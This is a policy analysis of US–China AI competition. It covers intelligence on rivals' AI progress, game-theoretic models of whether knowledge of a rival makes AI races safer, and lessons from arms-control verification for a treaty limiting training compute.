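The lag between two countries' internal models can be longer or shorter than the lag between their public ones, because companies wait different lengths of time before releasing a model. Suppose Chinese models reach the public seven months after American models of the same ability. If American companies wait three months before release and Chinese companies wait one, the internal lag is nine months. If Chinese companies wait five months, the internal lag is five. Each government has to guess how long the other side's companies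 wait, and its guess may affect how fast it races.

Foreign testers may also have fewer models to examine in future. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### Purposes and intentions

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Observers won't be able to tell from the buildings what the chips are for. According to TechNode (2026), unnamed people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that DeepSeek means to use them to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them. It can also be unclear who is using a site. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips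 in Omaha, but marks as speculative its identification of Google DeepMind as the user. A government would probably need the operator's records or cooperation, or a source inside the company, to establish what a particular run was for.

Leaders' intentions are even harder to learn, and better measurements of capability may not help much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, which suggests that Washington's own view of what would make a deal acceptable is also unclear. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind, but Qian argues that these results do not settle fears of a secret Chinese advantage, and that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

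### Who collects the information

In the United States, CAISI does much of the public work of assessing rivals' AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs it to study advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the use of foreign AI, and the state of international competition. The plan is presidential policy rather than a statute, so a later president could drop these tasks without asking Congress.

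The two House committees also gathered information during a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, received classified briefings, and wrote a classified annex to their report.

Private organisations supply some of what a government would otherwise have to collect. Epoch AI publishes its estimates, while SemiAnalysis sells access to a data-centre model that also relies on satellite imagery, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Both governments can read the published estimates, so these give neither an advantage.

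The secret part of the effort is probably much larger, but its cost is not public. *Beyond Decision Superiority* (Borja, 2025) puts total American intelligence spending at $106.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and the request for military intelligence at $33.6 billion for fiscal 2026. The breakdown is classified, so these figures show only that a serious effort on Chinese AI might need a small share of the total.

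### The second return to theft

Stealing a rival's model weights or training methods can improve the thief's own AI programme, which satellite images of a data centre do not. The thief can run a stolen model without paying to train it, and can use stolen methods to get more from the chips it already has. Theft can therefore lead to better terms in negotiations, and to a stronger programme if the talks fail.

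Borja gives the Cold War precedent of Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet scientist who secretly photographed documents on Soviet radar for the CIA. The United States used the documents to understand Soviet air defences and to develop radar jammers and missiles that could defeat them.

The closest public evidence in AI concerns distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities copied this way. The committees were arguing for penalties on the practice, and its effect is difficult to separate from that of the companies' own research. Copied outputs also give a developer less than stolen weights would. But if the committees are even partly right, the measured lag is a poor guide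 to how fast Chinese companies could advance without American models to copy.

Case A suggests that the second return can make a negotiation fail, though this is an inference and not a result from any of these sources. The proposer's breakdown value was 0.2, a strong receiver's was 0.6, and perfect intelligence let the proposer reach a deal every time. Suppose the proposer gets that intelligence by stealing the receiver's methods, which also improve its own programme. If the proposer's breakdown value rises to 0.3, it still prefers the 0.4 it keeps in a deal with a strong receiver. If the value rises to 0.5, the proposer would rather race, and talks with a strong receiver fail, as they did before it had any intelligence.

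The result depends on how much the victim, the strong receiver, loses from the theft. If its breakdown value fell by as much as the thief's rose, the two sides would still have 0.2 to share, and only the terms would change. That is plausible if they care mainly about which of them is ahead. If they value advanced AI for its own sake, the thief probably gains more than the victim loses, and the bargaining range shrinks.

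The value of stolen material also depends on whether it reaches people who can use it. Borja, a US Navy intelligence officer, writes that even American weapons programmes often lack the intelligence they need because too few analysts support them. An agency that stole a rival's training methods would have to get them to private AI companies.

A government that expects to benefit from using stolen AI models has a reason to steal them even if it never intends to negotiate, so heavy spying on AI companies is weak evidence that it is preparing for talks. Its agencies may also put more effort into stealing models than into counting chips, although a chip count would be more useful for setting a compute threshold.

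## Does knowing a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

A government that learns how far its rival has got may still fail to reach a deal, and the two would then keep racing with better knowledge of each other. If that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, it lowers both sides' breakdown value, which is what each can expect if talks fail. Models differ on whether it does. In some, developers who know their positions in the race take more risks, while in others they can slow down only if each can see what the other is doing.

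### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its project succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

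A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005, but it would add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut. The stronger team wins and there is no disaster.

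If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, which gives safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6 in this example. The stronger team still wins, but its safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one knows its lead is only 0.4. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team could win by choosing a level just below 0.1. The weaker team would then have almost a 10 per cent chance of success, which is better than the 0 it gets from losing. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster to 60 per cent. At that level, the weaker team cannot overtake it even by abandoning safety.

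The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams and averages over all the capabilities they might have.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But that condition requires teams to be ignorant of their own capability too. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers that can compare their models with a rival's on public tests know more than that. The last two columns are the relevant ones for a government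 deciding whether to study its rival. Learning about the rival raises the risk in the second and third rows, makes no difference in the first, and lowers it in the fourth, where the teams are less hostile.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a similar trade-off between safety and performance for states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but harder if they discover they are close.

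According to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, revealing both teams' capabilities lowers the risk if the weaker team has less than half the capability of the stronger one, and raises it otherwise. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, for example, the risk would fall from 10 per cent to zero, because the weaker team could not catch up by abandoning safety. The two cases are equally likely, but the increases in risk are larger on average than the reductions.

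Whether knowing the size of a lead would make a race safer therefore depends on how much time a developer can save by neglecting safety, though this is an inference from the model. CAISI measured American models as six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If skipping tests and precautions saved two months, the follower could not close that gap by doing so, and the leader could be careful without falling behind. If it saved a year, accurate knowledge of the gap would make both sides less careful.

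Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of winning. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the highest score always wins, so the paper's results may exaggerate the danger in races where luck matters more.

### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms in that position would stop without such an agreement. They suggest their model may also apply to countries.

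Each firm decides at every moment whether to continue developing its technology or stop permanently. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends, at the latest, when the risk is so high that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed at its current level. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that this limit holds in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own plan.

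A detection lag, the time between a rival's action and its discovery, weakens this reasoning. A firm that stops first loses ground until the other notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the lag is long enough, both firms race until disaster in one equilibrium, although they stop in others.

If one unit of time is a year, the risk of disaster in one of the paper's examples is about 63 per cent in the first year of racing, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. Endless racing can then be an equilibrium only if the average lag exceeds 15 years. Firms this patient will wait a long time for the rival to notice, because safe profits that last forever are worth far more than a short race. If they discounted the future at 50 per cent a year, an average lag of three years would be enough for endless racing to be an equilibrium.

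Faster detection also limits how far the firms overshoot the point where they should have stopped. Each would prefer to stop second and gain a small lead, but that lead can grow only until the second firm notices that the first has stopped, and delay puts both at risk. In the same example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula limits the average overshoot to about 15 days if detection takes a day on average, with at most a 4 per cent risk of disaster. If detection takes a week, the limit rises to five months, and if it takes more than about 20 days, the formula gives no limit. The actual overshoot could be much smaller than these limits.

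### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can then increase the danger before reducing it.

Suppose first that two firms expect to stop at the same time. Each is tempted to continue a little longer to confirm that the other has stopped, but if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. Faster detection strengthens this temptation, because a firm can get confirmation sooner and runs less risk while waiting.

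The alternative is for one firm to stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes this more attractive, because a rival willing to follow will notice sooner. Detection can be too fast for the firms to stop together but still too slow for either to stop first.

In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes three years on average, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, racing forever is the only equilibrium. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm may find it worthwhile to stop first.

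An 8 per cent chance is very little trust, though the paper classes it as intermediate. If each firm saw a 50 per cent chance that the other was willing to stop, and detection took two years on average, the chance that two willing firms would race forever would be under 5 per cent. So the example shows that faster detection can do harm, but only when each firm thinks the other is very unlikely to be willing to stop. If each put that likelihood below about 5 per cent, neither would stop, however fast detection was. A government as sure of Beijing's bad faith as Dodge and Hochberg are would probably be in that position.

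### Progress hidden inside a laboratory

Even a government that monitors every released AI model may not see what its rival is developing internally. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines this problem with a different formal model. Firms can slow down, pause and resume, and safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of a firm's top development speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced technology gets ahead of safety research. Two firms are pacing if both develop at speed g, and racing if both develop at top speed.

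A firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until it deploys the new model. During that time it can race while its rival advances only as fast as safety research, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. A twelve-month lag would double that. The firm keeps its lead if both race afterwards.

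The risk of disaster determines whether this prospect prevents pacing. The next table applies the formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to an invented case in which a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 22 per cent. Firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and g is one half. The rate of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research. A rate of 0.2 means an 18 per cent risk over a year.

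| Annual rate of disaster | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | None: firms race even if they see everything |
| 0.13 | Just under 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4½ years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

At the lowest rate, each firm would do better if both raced, so knowing a rival's progress cannot help. At the highest rate, a firm would not want to get ahead of safety research even if nobody was watching. Hidden progress matters only at rates in between, where a firm keeps pace with safety research because it expects its rival to start racing if the rival catches it cheating. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium however long or short the disclosure lag, so prompt disclosure can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

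The model also assumes that a hidden system creates no profit and no danger until the firm deploys it. If a firm used an unreleased system to speed up its research, its lead could exceed L(1 − g). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in AI companies could shorten the lag.

### Uncertainty and the room for a pause

In their May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a pause is easier to sustain when countries don't know whether superintelligence is feasible. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. They model two countries that each choose once between racing and pausing. The model assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a country that races wins, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no risk if a country that pauses wins.

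Suppose the two countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything. When uncertainty is 0.1 on Roussel and colleagues' measure, a mutual pause is stable if each country's loss from a catastrophe would be more than 1.59 times the value of a safe victory. When uncertainty is 0.2, this threshold falls to 0.76. Mutual racing can also be stable above these thresholds, until the loss reaches about 8.9 times the value of a safe victory at 0.1 and about 2.2 times at 0.2. Beyond that, each country would pause whatever the other did.

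In their formulas, however, one of the countries always wins, even when both pause, so the uncertainty is really about which country wins, not whether superintelligence is feasible. A higher value means luck counts for more and speed for less, so the result is close to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that less decisive races are usually safer. Adding a chance that superintelligence is impossible would not by itself change the thresholds, because racing and pausing lead to the same outcome if it is impossible. It would favour a pause if racing cost money, since a country would waste that money if the technology proved impossible.

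The model also suggests that rivals who are far apart do not always compete less. Suppose the leading country would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, the measure of uncertainty is 0.1, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good. The leader then pauses, but the follower still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent.

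Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap itself would also make a pause easier. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

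Unsafe development also paid more in each round. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

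At the maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who always chose unsafe development against a safe rival would earn 121.6 over nine rounds, the average length of a race, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping it. The expected payoff was therefore about 12, compared with 59 each for two players who always chose safe development. Participants still often chose unsafe development.

The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

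The title's claim comes from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rival's last move. Among those who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence for an effect of being ahead or behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival made slightly more unsafe choices when they were ahead.

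*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical analysis of races between states, also suggests that falling behind does not always make a country reckless. It finds that if the country that is behind is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderately hostile, it will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Participants in the experiment always saw their rival's moves, payoffs, accumulated risk and position, so the results cannot show whether hiding this information would have made them more careful. The results do suggest that people respond to what a rival does, which a model with a single choice leaves out.

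### Knowing position and knowing actions

The models reach opposite conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what a party learns and whether it can respond.

| Model | Choice | What more information reveals | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Once | Capabilities | Usually higher for close rivals, lower for distant ones |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Continuous, but stopping is permanent | Whether the rival has stopped | Usually lower, but can be higher if trust is very low |
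| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Continuous and reversible | Whether the rival has secretly sped up | Lower in the middle range of risk |

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, without first seeing its rival's choice, so it cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. It can use information about capabilities only to work out how much safety it must give up to win.

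In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, each firm can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Without that ability the result reverses, because a firm whose rival would never find out that it had stopped would always gain less by stopping alone than by racing on. Armstrong and colleagues did not model a race in which teams could watch each other's safety levels and respond, but in such a race each team could presumably also offer to be careful for as long as the other was.

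Governments gathering intelligence before AI talks mostly learn about a rival's position in the race, such as how many chips it has or how good its released models are. It is harder to observe whether the rival has slowed down or secretly sped up. Yet intelligence about position is the kind whose effect on safety is most doubtful.

### The race if talks fail

Information about position can still be worth having if it makes a deal more likely. In the first row of the table for Armstrong and colleagues' model, the enmity and the maximum capability are both 1. If a deal guaranteed full safety, the two teams together would get 1 from it. Without a deal, they would get 0.5 if they knew nothing and 0.33 if they knew both capabilities.

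If talks would succeed half the time without any information, the teams' combined expected payoff would be 0.75. Once each team knows both teams' capabilities, talks must succeed at least 62.5 per cent of the time to match that, because failure is now more dangerous. The added danger also gives the teams more to gain from a deal, which may help them reach one. But if talks fail for another reason, such as disagreement over inspections, the information will only have made the race more dangerous.

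Detecting a rival's actions faster can benefit both sides even if they never sign an agreement. If it lets them pace their AI development without a treaty, both would do better if talks failed, and a treaty would have less to add. Money spent on detection would then benefit both sides whether or not the talks succeeded.

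## How does expected verification change the incentive to spy first?

A government might see little reason to have spies count its rival's chips before a deal if it expects inspectors to count them afterward. But it may need its own count to tell whether the rival has declared everything. And if the rival refuses inspections because they would reveal too much, spying may be the only way to learn anything.

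### Why proof of compliance can threaten security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit weapons when a deal would save both sides the cost of arming. They argue that the obstacle is the transparency-security trade-off rather than fear of secret cheating, since a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

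Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as building up its own forces or going to war. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept, and whether to invest secretly in arms. If the investment succeeds, both states know at once. If it fails, the watching state may still detect the attempt, and monitors make detection more likely. But what the monitors learn may also help the watching state in a war or an arms race.

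For a deal to work, monitoring must therefore make cheating risky enough that the first state complies, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But it must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement.

An example with invented figures shows how the two can conflict. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states together, while an arms race would give the watching state 6 and the other state 2. If the second state succeeded in arming secretly, it could demand 9. Each attempt costs 0.1 and has a one in ten chance of success, and both states value each period 10 per cent less than the one before. Under Coe and Vaynman's formulas, the second state will comply if the watching state would detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts.

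If satellites and spies would detect only 5 per cent of violations, the second state has to admit monitors for a deal to last. Access that raises detection to 22 per cent is enough if the monitors learn nothing else of military use. But if what they see would raise the watching state's payoff from an arms race to 7 and lower the other's to 1, detection has to reach 27 per cent, because the watching state must then get at least 7 from the deal and has less to offer as a reward for compliance. If access raised the watching state's payoff from a race above about 7.4, no deal would last, however good the detection, because that state would demand so much that the other would do better to expel the monitors and arm.

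Coe and Vaynman find that without such leaks, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be in a worse military position than if there were no deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

In the model, both states know everything except whether the second state has secretly invested in arms. The model therefore does not include intelligence gathered before a deal, and any conclusions about early spying are inferences from it.

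### Inspections in Iraq, between the wars and in the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam was hiding weapons.

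Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that, without the trade-off, inspections would have satisfied Washington and prevented the 2003 war. This conclusion depends on their view that Washington wanted to remove Saddam largely because of the weapons. If it had other strong reasons, better inspections might not have prevented the war.

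Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and journalists could watch being built, but did not limit armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the bargaining model's terms, inspectors would have revealed how weak Britain's position would be if talks failed.

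The clearest Cold War case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. These missiles moved on vehicles, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later decided it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, concluded that its generals' objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Mikhail Gorbachev also became Soviet leader in 1985, so the sensor was not the only reason for the treaty.

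The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off can matter in the most expensive rivalries. But three chosen settings are not enough to establish how often it prevents a deal.

### Where AI training fits

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes this to two characteristics. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. If the two look alike, an agreement needs closer monitoring. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

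Vaynman and Volpe apply these ideas to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| No | Low | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | High | Warships, aircraft | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
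| No | High | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

They call the last category a dead zone. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The only arms agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

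Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, but they do not rate AI training separately. Training is highly integrated, because one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Its distinguishability depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on training models for military use would require inspectors to establish the purpose of each run. Compliance with the declared-training-run agreement that Daley describes depends only on whether a run exceeded the threshold and whether the developer declared it. That is easier to check, though outsiders still cannot easily tell training from other work. This suggests that training belongs somewhere between warships and the dead zone. Daley similarly places it between missile silos and biotechnology.

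States may be able to make the military uses of a technology easier to distinguish from the civilian ones. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 partly because Soviet military rockets and space rockets used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s, the military rockets were in underground silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped the missile talks more than better satellites did, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites.

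AI data centres might allow something similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. A data centre with slow network cables could therefore run models for customers but not train large ones. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing what the customers were doing.

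### When declarations can replace early intelligence

Intelligence gathered before a deal is worth less if the parties can correct their mistakes afterwards. Suppose Washington does not know how large a training run China can manage, and so has an even chance of agreeing to a bad threshold and losing 0.1 a year while it lasts. Intelligence that prevents the mistake is worth 0.25 on average if the threshold lasts five years, but only 0.05 if the two countries will reset it after one year using the chip inventories that each has declared. A study that cost 0.1 would be worth buying only in the first case. None of the sources makes this calculation, but it follows because the declarations would later provide the information that spies could have gathered before the deal.

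The parties must be able to change the terms. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. It lets the head of a technical body make urgent changes to the compute thresholds, but these last only 30 days unless an executive council approves them. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can refuse. A government that benefits from the original threshold could therefore keep it, so intelligence gathered before the negotiations would retain much of its value.

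Declarations also arrive too late to help a government decide whether to sign. They do not reveal what else the rival would have accepted, or how well either side would do in a race. And if the terms depend on the declarations, each side has a reason to declare whatever will get it better terms.

### When a declaration needs checking

A government learns little from a rival's declaration unless it has its own estimate to compare it with. Suppose China declares 800,000 advanced chips. If American agencies had already estimated that it had between 750,000 and 850,000, the declaration would be reassuring. If they had estimated between 500,000 and 1.5 million, China could be hiding almost half its stock. So expecting a declaration can make early intelligence more valuable. The agencies need to make their estimate before the other side knows it will have to declare its chips, because a government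 planning to cheat could start hiding them once it knows.

Iraq shows what can go wrong without a reliable estimate. The United States had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of the biological programme became known only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. When American agencies later found no direct evidence of weapons, they assumed that Iraq had hidden them well. Better knowledge of the original programmes might have made Iraq's disarmament easier to believe, although Coe and Vaynman do not draw this conclusion.

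Early intelligence can also help inspectors decide where to look. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, per country each year. If 200 sites look suspicious and one contains an illegal cluster, inspecting 20 at random gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If intelligence narrows the list to 40 sites, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

Good intelligence may therefore let a government accept fewer inspections, which makes a deal safer for the other side. In the numerical example, a state whose own satellites and spies could detect 22 per cent of attempts would need no inspectors. Its spending on intelligence could then allow a deal that both sides wanted, as in case A. That spending would have to continue after the deal, because a single estimate cannot reveal later cheating.

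### Inspection as a substitute for theft

Inspections may also give a state technical secrets that it would otherwise have to steal. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Before a run in that range, the developer must show the technical body all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model.

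The draft prohibits the inspectors from removing data and requires safeguards against copying. But it requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering it. Taken literally, this second requirement would give each government any copy of the other's models that the technical body had obtained.

These secrets would be worth less under the draft than they are today, because the draft also bans larger training runs and permits only approved training methods. But under the declared-training-run agreement, both countries would keep developing more powerful models, and each could use what it learned to improve its own.

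Presumably, the prospect of inspections has mixed effects on spying before a deal. A government that is confident inspections will reveal a rival's training methods has less reason to steal them. If it doubts that the talks will succeed, or expects the rival to hide its best work before inspectors arrive, it has a reason to steal them now. A government might also demand more access than it needs to check compliance. A rival that suspects this may refuse even necessary access, as Iraq did.

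### Three inspections or seven

A government must decide how much doubt to accept, however much it learns. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy.

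As an invented example, suppose instruments recorded 40 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 64 per cent chance. Scientists could calculate these odds, but not whether a one in three chance of exposure would deter Moscow or how much an undetected test would matter. Daley argues that both three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so agreeing on a number between three and seven might not have produced a deal. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

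Both sides of the domestic argument used the technical uncertainty to support their case. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban emphasised that possibility, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

Daley expects similar arguments over a compute threshold. Governments would have to decide the smallest undeclared run they must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. Opponents could cite any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. More intelligence would not settle this dispute, although it might rule out the most extreme claims.

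Daley therefore wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. AI would need results much faster, and Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Both countries would have access to the results, so joint testing is less likely than spying on a rival's chips to give either side an advantage in the talks.

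### Better analysis for monitors and spies

Daley agrees that better tools for analysing data could ease the trade-off by letting monitors learn more from less access, but argues that they would also help monitors discover secrets. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing capacity is. A government could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. The inspected state may restrict access because of what its rival might eventually learn. The rival is then less certain of compliance and asks for more access.

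The earlier example shows both effects. Suppose inspections would detect 20 per cent of attempts to cheat and would raise the watching state's arms-race payoff to 7. No deal is possible, because detection is below the required 27 per cent. Better analysis that raised detection to 40 per cent and revealed nothing else would make a deal possible. If it also raised the arms-race payoff to 7.5, there would still be no deal, because that is above the limit of about 7.4.

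Daley's argument is strongest for information that a state must agree to hand over. Refusing a treaty does not stop foreign satellites from photographing a country's data centres, so better analysis of those photographs gives the country no extra reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman suggest that better remote sensing has made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors.

Monitors could also use checks that reveal less. Chips might produce a cryptographic record that shows how much computing they did but not the training method. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but doubts this proves the approach would work against a hostile state. He wants the inspected country to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. But these safeguards could not control what the other side's intelligence agencies inferred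 by combining the results with their own information.

Scher and colleagues suggest some simpler options, such as measuring a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic. Their draft would also allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive military sites. They think chips secure enough for remote monitoring are probably two to five years away, though less secure versions might take only months. In the meantime, they would require inspectors to be present or the chips to be switched off. A government entering talks soon therefore could not rely only on checks that reveal little about its facilities.

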